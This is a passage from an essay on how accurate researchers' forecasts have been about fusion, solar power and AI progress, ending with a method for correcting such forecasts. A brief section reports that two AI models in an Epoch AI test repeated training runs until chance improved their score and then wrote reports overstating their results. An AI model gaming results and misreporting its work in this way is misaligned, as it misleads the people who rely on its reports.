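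Some of the predictions will be hard to score. The tenth is that discoveries "will lead to" cures for dozens of genetic diseases, which could mean that patients are cured by 2030 or only that researchers have made the necessary discoveries by then. The ninth, as published in 2020, was that people of diverse ancestry would "benefit equitably" from genomics. The version now on NHGRI's website, which the institute revised in 2025 to match the US administration's priorities, is only that they "will all benefit". Unequal benefits would satisfy the new wording but not the old, so anyone scoring the list in 2030 should use the 2020 text.

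## Energy research: fusion came late and solar power came early

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and researchers have hoped since the 1950s to generate electricity from it. In February 1968, the fusion scientist David Rose predicted in Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years, and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that. Temming reprinted the forecast half a century later in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. Rose's forecast implied that fusion might reach the grid between about 1993 and 2003, but no fusion plant supplies a grid today.

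Solar panels, however, became cheap much sooner than most specialists expected. Energy researchers have therefore been both far too optimistic and far too pessimistic about their own field.

### From "years away" to dates

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected forecasts of how long fusion would take from 45 sources published between 1986 and 2022. They separated forecasts for demonstration plants, the first to send power to the grid, from those for commercial plants, and fitted curves to both sets. They concluded that researchers now expect fusion in 17.8 years, so the old joke that it is always 30 years away is wrong.

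That sounds like progress, but adding each estimate to the year it applies to gives a different impression.

| Year of estimate | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Between 1993 and 2013, the expected date for fusion moved back by about 28 years, to 2041. It then stayed there until 2023. A stable date is better than one that keeps moving back, and it is what an accurate forecast would produce, but nobody will know for some time whether this one is accurate.

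The data behind these dates are weak. Takeda and his co-authors counted any mention of a number as a forecast, including in the joke that fusion is always decades away, because they thought a writer who repeats the joke probably shares the sentiment. About 11 of the 26 figures for commercial plants come from versions of the joke. One forecast of 50 years comes from a 2011 book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. The figures for demonstration plants include fewer jokes, but only one, a remark from 1989, dates from before 2000, so the estimate for 1993 depends heavily on it.

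The straight-line trends are no more reliable. According to the review's regression table, the predicted wait fell by 0.25 years per year for demonstration plants and by 0.43 for commercial ones. (One sentence of the review's text swaps the two figures.) Neither trend is statistically significant, with p-values of 0.21 and 0.17. Even at face value, a fall of 0.25 years per year means that the predicted date of the first demonstration plant moved seven and a half years later each decade, because the wait has to fall by a full year every year for the date to stay the same. The curved models are significant and fit better, but they explain less than half of the variation.

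Takeda also has a stake in the answer because he co-founded a fusion engineering company. He says so in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, where he repeated the 17.8-year figure in May 2026 as evidence of progress.

Some insiders were more careful. In a 1989 report, one of the 45 sources, a US government committee led by the physicist John Holdren predicted that magnetic fusion would reach large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later. That forecast could still be right. The committee was studying the cost and safety of future reactors, which may have made its members think about the obstacles that would remain after the physics problems were solved.

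### Did the money fail to arrive?

Fusion researchers often reply that their forecasts assumed funding that never came. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, told Gizmodo that optimism about fusion had implied "adequate and sustained funding". He added that many colleagues left when funding was scarce and did not return, so the field lost practical experience that later funding could not immediately replace.

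The best evidence for this defence is a 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, which set out five levels of funding. The most generous would lead to a demonstration plant in 1990, and the next three to plants in 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest level, the planners thought a practical plant might never follow. In 1980, Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but did not provide the money. For 1996, it cut the fusion budget by about a third, to $244 million. After inflation, this was well below even the plan's lowest level.

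The 1976 dates therefore depended on funding that Congress did not provide, and the planners correctly predicted what would happen at the lowest level of funding. This does not excuse Rose's prediction, which, as Science News reported it, did not mention money. Outsiders also had to allow for the chance that Congress would not pay.

More money might not have been enough either. In the early 1980s, physicists found that tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the hot fuel in a magnetic field, lost heat faster as the heating power increased. They soon discovered a better way of running the machines, but the planners of 1976 could not have known about the problem or its solution. To have a plant in 1990, engineers would have had to design it while researchers were still working out how the hot fuel behaves.

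Projects that did receive large sums have also been late. The clearest example is ITER, a tokamak that 35 nations are building in France. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* gives 2026 as the original date for its first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily. In 2010, ITER's council moved the date to March 2027. By 2016 it was 2035, and the schedule proposed in 2024 moves it to 2039. Between 2010 and 2024, the expected wait for these experiments fell only from nearly 17 years to about 15.

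ITER's problems included late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator and the pandemic. Slides by Becoulet, who presented the new schedule, also list "unrealistic plans" among the causes. People inside a project rarely admit this, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that money alone explains fusion's delays.

### Ignition and the gap that remained

In 2010, the inventor Danny Hillis registered a public prediction with Long Now, a foundation he helped start. He predicted that by the end of 2020 an experiment would demonstrate a controlled fusion reaction "producing more harnessable energy than was used to ignite it", and he thought lasers were the most likely method. In December 2022, two years after his deadline, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California used lasers to produce a reaction that released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

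Also in 2010, NIF's director, Ed Moses, made a bolder forecast, telling a Long Now audience that a laser fusion engine could produce "clean fusion power this decade". Moses knew far more about the machine than Hillis did, but his forecast was much further off, perhaps because Hillis had predicted a technical target, a successful experiment, while Moses had predicted a practical use, power generation, which fusion still hasn't achieved in 2026.

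Even Hillis's wording can be disputed. The 2022 reaction produced more energy than the laser light carried, but much less than the facility drew from the grid to make that light. Physicists use Q for the ratio of fusion energy to the energy that reaches the fuel. A Q above 1 is a scientific milestone, but a power station also has to produce enough energy to cover the losses in its own equipment and have electricity left to sell.

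Holdren, who was President Obama's science adviser, estimated those losses in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026). NIF's best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules. A plant might turn that into 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed. In 2023, the Joint European Torus (JET), a British-based tokamak, produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds. This was a third of the heating power, but the whole machine used about 500 megawatts of electricity. Holdren calculated that JET fell short of true breakeven by a factor of about 70.

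The amount of electricity that NIF and JET used makes the remaining work on fusion look somewhat harder than it is. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion technology at NIF's parent laboratory, says NIF's designers wanted data for national security and were not trying to save electricity. JET used copper magnets, which waste a lot of power, while newer tokamaks use superconducting ones. Better equipment could close much of the gap between the electricity a machine uses and the energy it produces, without any improvement in the fusion reaction.

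But Holdren's other objections do not depend on those machines. Fast neutrons from the reaction weaken a reactor's structure and make it radioactive. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so a plant would have to breed its own. A laser plant would need about ten shots a second, while NIF manages about two a day at best. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. His view is useful because he spent decades in fusion research and no longer depends on it, though he admits that he has not followed the field closely since 2017. A successful commercial reactor is also a harder goal than a first delivery of electricity. If a company put fusion power on the grid in 2035 but the plant cost too much to copy, Holdren could still be right.

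### What the current dates look like in late 2026

Private fusion companies now offer another test of whether a lack of money was the main obstacle. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital in the fusion industry, which implies a total of roughly $13 billion. The table compares earlier dates from the best-known projects with where they stand now.

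| Milestone | Earlier date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC: first operation | 2025 | Expected in 2027 |
| Polaris: net electricity | 2024 | Not demonstrated, and the goal is now weaker |
| Orion: electricity for the grid | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| ITER: deuterium-tritium experiments | 2026 | Expected in 2039 |

SPARC is Commonwealth's demonstration tokamak near Boston. The encyclopedia article *SPARC (tokamak)* says that it was once due to start in 2025, after a magnet test in 2021. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it would be nearly complete by the end of the year and produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion occurs, in 2027. The company's chief executive said in the summer that it was about 80% complete, and Fusion Energy Base reported that construction should finish in early to mid 2027. If so,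 SPARC will have taken about six years to go from magnet test to operation instead of four, which is a long delay, though small by the standards of fusion.

The company has published its reasons for expecting SPARC to reach a Q above 1, and outsiders can check some of them. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) explains that the design aims for a Q above 10, which leaves a wide margin. Reviewers' main worry had been the new superconducting magnets, and the company has since tested 13 of the large ones. The company can also choose between a stronger magnetic field and a more demanding way of running the plasma. Shankland is the company's head of content, so the account is selective, but the wide margin and the tested magnets are still better evidence than general confidence. The article's schedule deserves less trust, because it says that operation will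 start "in coming months" when the machine may have needed ten more months of construction.

Commonwealth's first power plant, ARC, is due to supply the grid in the early 2030s. Success at SPARC would make ARC more likely, but SPARC will not show that a plant can breed enough tritium or survive years of neutron damage. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory, another of Gizmodo's experts, notes that nobody has yet achieved the required rates of tritium breeding and recycling.

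Helion, a company in Washington state, has made the most aggressive promises. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, compresses them and tries to recover electricity directly from the magnetic field, without a steam turbine. Helion once expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine uses, in 2024. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company now aims only at "demonstrating electricity from fusion". The new goal requires only that some fusion energy becomes electricity, so Polaris could meet it and still consume far more than it produces. Helion says it dropped the old term because the industry had not defined it well.

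Helion has changed the goal for Orion, its first power plant, in a similar way. It used to predict on its website that the plant would produce electricity by 2028, but now it promises "initial operations" there without defining them. In February, Helion's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that the first electricity was still on schedule for 2028, though he called the date "aggressive". A few months later, another executive said there was "no universe" in which the plant would reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028.

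Helion's contract with Microsoft includes financial penalties for late delivery, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, so the promise resembles a bet. But the penalties are weak evidence that Helion's leaders believe the date, because the company has also gained a great deal from promising early delivery, including a valuation of $15.5 billion.

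Helion's critics include John Slough, a co-founder who has since split with the company. He argues that such violent collisions make the plasma unstable before enough fusion can take place. Helion replies that its pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. Outsiders have trouble judging this dispute because the company publishes little data on its plasmas. GeekWire reports that Helion is building a small machine called Tiny Merge to study how the plasma rings form and merge, after new results raised further questions. Studying such a basic step is a sensible precaution, but it is also a sign that Helion is building a plant before finishing the science behind it.

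ITER has recently done better. Its council reported in November 2025 that the project was somewhat ahead of its 2024 schedule and under its planned cost. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the seventh in late November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The new schedule is more realistic than the old ones, and workers have now done the same lift seven times. It is still harder to predict when the later experiments will happen, because nobody has done them before.

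New promises continue to appear. In December 2026, the European Commission published a roadmap towards commercial fusion by 2034 (*EU unveils fusion energy roadmap, pledging power plants and pilot facilities*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A European roadmap from 2012, one of Takeda's sources, had aimed for fusion electricity by 2050. More cautious insiders have also moved their dates to earlier years. Troy Carter of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who led a 2021 report that set 2040 as the target for a US pilot plant, now considers the 2030s feasible.

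### Solar and wind became cheap early

Solar panels already worked in the 1950s, so forecasters of solar power mostly had to predict its price. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 specialists for the probability that panels would reach certain prices. Most considered $1.20 per watt likely by 2030, and prices fell below that by about 2012. Only seven of the 18 thought $0.30 per watt by 2030 was more likely than not. By 2020, manufacturers were selling standard panels for less than that.

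Wind specialists made a similar error. In 2015, 163 surveyed experts typically expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* and found that costs had fallen far faster than the first group expected. The new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half as high as the old ones. The experts may have been slightly too hopeful this time about the next few years. Interest rates and material prices rose soon afterwards, and developers cancelled several large offshore wind farms in 2023.

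Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They checked experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what simple statistical models would have predicted from the cost data available at the time. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But nearly all the forecasts from both experts and models underestimated progress.

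Large computer models of the energy system did even worse when their builders chose the rate of progress themselves. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 such projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

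The solar and wind experts had also chosen their fields and stood to gain from their success, so selection and self-interest do not always make insiders too optimistic. The comparison with fusion is imperfect because these experts were answering researchers' surveys that asked for careful ranges, while many statements about fusion came from people who were seeking money or repeating a joke.

Money may explain part of both errors. Meng and colleagues suggest that solar costs fell faster than expected because of government policies and market changes. Germany and other countries paid generously for solar electricity, and Chinese companies built enormous factories to meet the demand. Fusion researchers received less support than they expected and solar researchers received more, and technical knowledge of either field was little help in predicting this.

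### Forecasts from cost curves

The models in these comparisons use a regularity called Wright's law, after an engineer who noticed it in aircraft production in the 1930s. It says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles:

cost = a × (total units produced)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number made, so b is about 0.32. If a panel costs £100 when the industry has made a million of them, it should cost £80 after two million and £64 after four million.

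To use Wright's law, a forecaster also has to predict production. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, the cost falls by about 57% in a decade. If it grows by 15% a year, the cost falls by only 36%. A simpler method, generalized from Moore's law for computer chips, assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year, regardless of production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both methods on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's law did slightly better, but the difference was small because production usually grew at a steady rate.

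Progress is not perfectly regular, so a good forecast needs a range. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond treated each technology's cost as a random walk with a downward trend. They took a form of the outside view, measuring how far past costs had strayed from their trends and using this to calculate how quickly the range should widen for forecasts further ahead.

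However, the record may make the method look more accurate than it is, because researchers have long series of prices mainly for products that people kept buying. A technology that failed after three years leaves little data, so a forecaster who relies on these collections may overestimate how often costs keep falling. The law also doesn't require every technology to become cheaper. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that nuclear reactors in France became more expensive as the country built more.

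### Why repetition matters

The French reactors may help explain why solar and fusion turned out so differently. A solar factory makes thousands of identical panels a day, so its engineers can change one step, see the result within weeks and try again. Each nuclear reactor takes years to build on its own site, often to a modified design and under new rules. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared many energy technologies and found that those with smaller units generally improved faster and spread sooner.

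Fusion has so far been more like the reactors than like solar panels. If fusion plants followed the same 20% rule as solar panels, ten doublings from a single plant would cut the cost to about 11% of the original, but would require 1,024 plants. The early doublings require few plants, but each might take years because engineers need to build and run one generation of plants before they can learn much from it.

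Turchi (2022), who has had a long career in plasma physics, compares fusion with electric rocket engines in *Fusion power's future*. People used to joke that these engines were also always 30 years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Turchi credits their success to frequent, quick rounds of testing, and fears that fusion machines may be too large and expensive to test this way. He is more hopeful about start-ups that make much smaller and cheaper machines, though he works for one.

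The two fields were also forecasting different kinds of event. By 2008, solar prices had been falling for three decades, and researchers needed only to judge how long the trend would continue. Fusion researchers were predicting something nobody had ever done, and one unsolved problem could hold up everything else. They also had no cost trend to extend, since one can't begin until the first plant works. Collins made both kinds of forecast about the genome, the first when he predicted the price of sequencing and the second when he predicted the new medicine.

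The division also exists within individual projects. Commonwealth makes its magnets in a factory and has tested 13 large ones with nearly identical results, so its engineers can use that record to forecast how the next one will perform. They have no such record for a plant that breeds its own fuel and runs for years. The promise of power in the early 2030s depends on both the magnets and the plant.

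## AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress

AI researchers' most famous early predictions were decades too early, but many of their recent forecasts of what AI models would be able to do have been too cautious. Energy researchers made the same two mistakes, but about different technologies. They were too optimistic about fusion and too pessimistic about solar power.

### Early predictions

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would fool about 30% of people into thinking it was human after a short conversation. No program could do that in 2000. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion 39 years later. In 1965, Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

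Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence, since their program had already proved theorems in logic. But proving a theorem is a clearly defined problem, and success at it turned out to be weak evidence of how soon computers would manage vaguer tasks such as seeing or holding a conversation.

These predictions may also make the field look more optimistic than it was, because confident predictions get repeated more often. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of the computer scientists he asked thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right.

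### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions, made from the 1950s onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

The most common forecast was that human-level AI was about twenty years away, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) falling 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a researcher who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important, but will probably have moved on before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions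 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. The clustering of predictions around twenty years ahead, whenever they were made, is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A twenty-year forecast made in 1965 was badly wrong, but nobody yet knows whether one made in 2012 is wrong, because it is for 2032. The clustering does suggest that many forecasters were not using evidence about the state of the field, since their forecasts should have changed as the field did.

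Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the analysis had used the wrong spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, 54% of those from AGI researchers gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people outside AI and futurism. The groups did differ, as the earlier comparison of AGI researchers with their colleagues also found,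 but this does not show which group was more accurate.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up that used case studies, found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. These findings do not depend on the spreadsheet.

### Surveys of thousands of researchers

Grace and colleagues later surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, rather than relying on researchers who choose to make public predictions. They had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* loosely reports this as a forecast about every job.

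A year earlier, the corresponding date had been 2060. It had hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the last two surveys. But researchers who knew the field well should have had some idea of what was coming, so such a large change suggests their earlier estimates were not very firm.

The wording of the question mattered even more. The survey asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every *occupation*. The first group's answer was 2047 and the second group's was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do everything an occupation consists of, so the two dates should be close together. The survey team assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap comes from the wording and not from differences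 between the groups. Forecasts were also later when the team named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year.

An outsider should therefore treat 2047 as a rough estimate. The surveys are more useful for nearer and more specific milestones, a few of which can now be checked. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. By October 2026, AI agents were already running much harder training experiments on their own.

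One early result does not refute a 50% forecast, but if a large share of milestones arrive early, the forecasts as a group predicted progress that was too slow. Checking this properly requires probabilities for many events, recorded in advance.

### Scored forecasts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute collected such probabilities in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, the generalists with excellent records described earlier. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to come due. Four concerned the abilities of AI models, and the table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

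| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were far too pessimistic. Treating each row as a yes-or-no question and each group's average as a single forecast gives Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than always saying 50%. Four questions are a small sample, and they are closely related, so one mistaken belief about the speed of progress could have skewed the forecasts on all four.

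The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but probably not because the experts were better forecasters in general. In the same tournament, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

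Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either.

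Later forecasts have been similarly cautious about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a very hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of these problems. That matched the median forecast for the end of 2030 almost five years early, though the model's score on the whole benchmark may differ.

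In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about AI models' "time horizons", which are estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

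A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected more. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that the time horizon at 50% reliability rose from about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022 to about 12 hours for one released in early 2026, doubling roughly every four or five months. At that rate, the 80% time horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours in April to about five hours by the end of December.

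### Forecasts that were still too optimistic

Forecasters have sometimes expected too much, even on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. When the best score was 72%, forecasters expected it to reach about 90% by the end of 2025, because companies were competing for high scores and benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. The best score ended the year closer to 80%. OpenAI later found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which may partly explain the shortfall.

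Prominent people in AI also make public predictions outside surveys. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five whose deadlines have passed, and judges that only one came true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, its 20% success rate is not evidence of how accurate AI researchers are in general.

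The successful prediction was about a technical target with an official mark scheme. Most of the misses were about AI changing how people work, which also depends on employers, regulators and the many parts of a job that no benchmark covers. Some of these may only have been early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the ledger lists this as a miss. By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every working day of human labour.

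Researchers who answer careful questions about measurable abilities have tended to expect too little progress, while leaders who make public promises about broad effects have often expected too much. The direction of error has therefore not simply reversed since the 1960s. It appears to have reversed partly because famous quotations from one period are compared with surveys from another.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

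Sam Altman announced on a livestream in October 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). "Intern-level" could mean many things, and Harvey mentions no test for it.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement gives evidence of progress but no threshold for meeting the goal. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks assigned by its researchers, and found that success rates generally rose between January and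 July. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

An intern also needs supervision, so this is compatible with OpenAI's definition. But the company chose the goal, defined it, measured it and announced the result, and a stricter definition could have produced a different answer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers the company's figures from November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

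Outside tests also show uneven ability. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that asked people to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a clear improvement on a well-defined task with a person in charge, the kind of work OpenAI's definition describes.

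Epoch AI ran a harder test of whether models could invent a useful training method themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The team gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips to improve on a strong existing method, and compared their results with those of a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method, which apparently reused older ideas, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not help.

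Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their results look much better than they were. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more cases. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

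These results do not contradict OpenAI's claim, because most people don't expect an intern to invent methods and choose good approaches to open questions. They are relevant to the company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. They also match what AI researchers predicted two years earlier in interviews for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*. The researchers expected AI to take over engineering, starting with coding, before it could generate ideas. Insiders seem to have predicted the order of events better than the dates.

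### Why capability forecasts were too slow

Researchers can measure many AI abilities automatically, for example by using a program to check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. A company can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward the successful ones. Everyone can also see which company is ahead. This makes scores rise quickly, sometimes faster than the ability that people care about. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for a particular test. On tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research, the best models scored 65% on average, much lower than their scores on many older benchmarks.

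The computation used to train leading models also grew steadily. Epoch AI has estimated that it increased four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, or about a hundredfold every three years. This improved many abilities at once, even without new ideas specific to each one. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. They argued that people can predict grind fairly well, but warned that a forecaster first has to show that grind is enough. Many forecasters in 2022 may have thought that difficult mathematics still required an insight, when much of the improvement came from larger models and more training. People also tend to underestimate compound growth, as the energy forecasters did with solar power.

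AI researchers also got feedback quickly. A team can try a change to a small model and see the effect within days, while fusion researchers may wait years for a new machine. Quick feedback should improve the forecasts as well as the technology, but only if forecasters write down their predictions and check them. Finally, a benchmark record takes only one success, and several well-funded companies were trying different approaches, as the COVID-19 vaccine developers had.

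None of these conditions is permanent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. As models master the tasks that a program can grade in minutes, researchers have to rely on longer projects and human judgement, which slow feedback and make scores easier to dispute.

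The conditions also vary within AI, so a record of beaten benchmarks is not a base rate for every AI forecast. For any other goal, including those set by interpretability researchers, an outsider can ask whether people outside the field accept some score as a measure of it, whether more computation would raise that score, how soon researchers find out that an attempt has failed, and whether one success by any group would be enough. Speeding up a training script meets most of these conditions, but deciding which research question is worth two years of work meets hardly any, since a good choice and a bad one may look the same for most of that time.

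## How to turn a researcher's forecast into a probability of one's own

Researchers were too optimistic about fusion and too pessimistic about solar panels, and clinical investigators predicted their results much better than their completion dates. No single discount would have corrected all of these forecasts. An outsider can instead correct each forecast using the record of similar ones, in six steps:

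1. Fix the claim, with a target, a date and a test of success.
2. Choose two or three reference classes.
3. Find the base rate in each class and combine them.
4. Remove the average optimism of people in the speaker's position.
5. Decide how much weight the rest of the forecast deserves.
6. Update the result as new evidence arrives.

The procedure adapts a method that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for correcting intuitive predictions.

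### From a claim to a base rate

When the head of the blood-test laboratory promises "a reliable test" within two years, the outsider has to decide what would count as success and ask the head for a probability. If the head won't give one, the outsider can assume that the head is about as confident as laboratory heads usually are. Once the outsider corrects for their average optimism, the forecast adds nothing to the base rate, which becomes the outsider's estimate.

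The reference classes should be chosen before looking up their success rates, because afterwards it is easy to pick the class with the most welcome answer. The projects counted should include abandoned and overdue ones. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson recommends weighting each class by its relevance. Suppose that 10% of new diagnostic tests reach a comparable goal in two years, along with 15% of blood tests for cancer and 30% of projects that already have a prototype. If the cancer tests get twice the weight of each of the other classes, the base rate is 17.5%.

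### The weighting formula

The next two steps fit into one formula, in which q is the outsider's probability and w is the weight:

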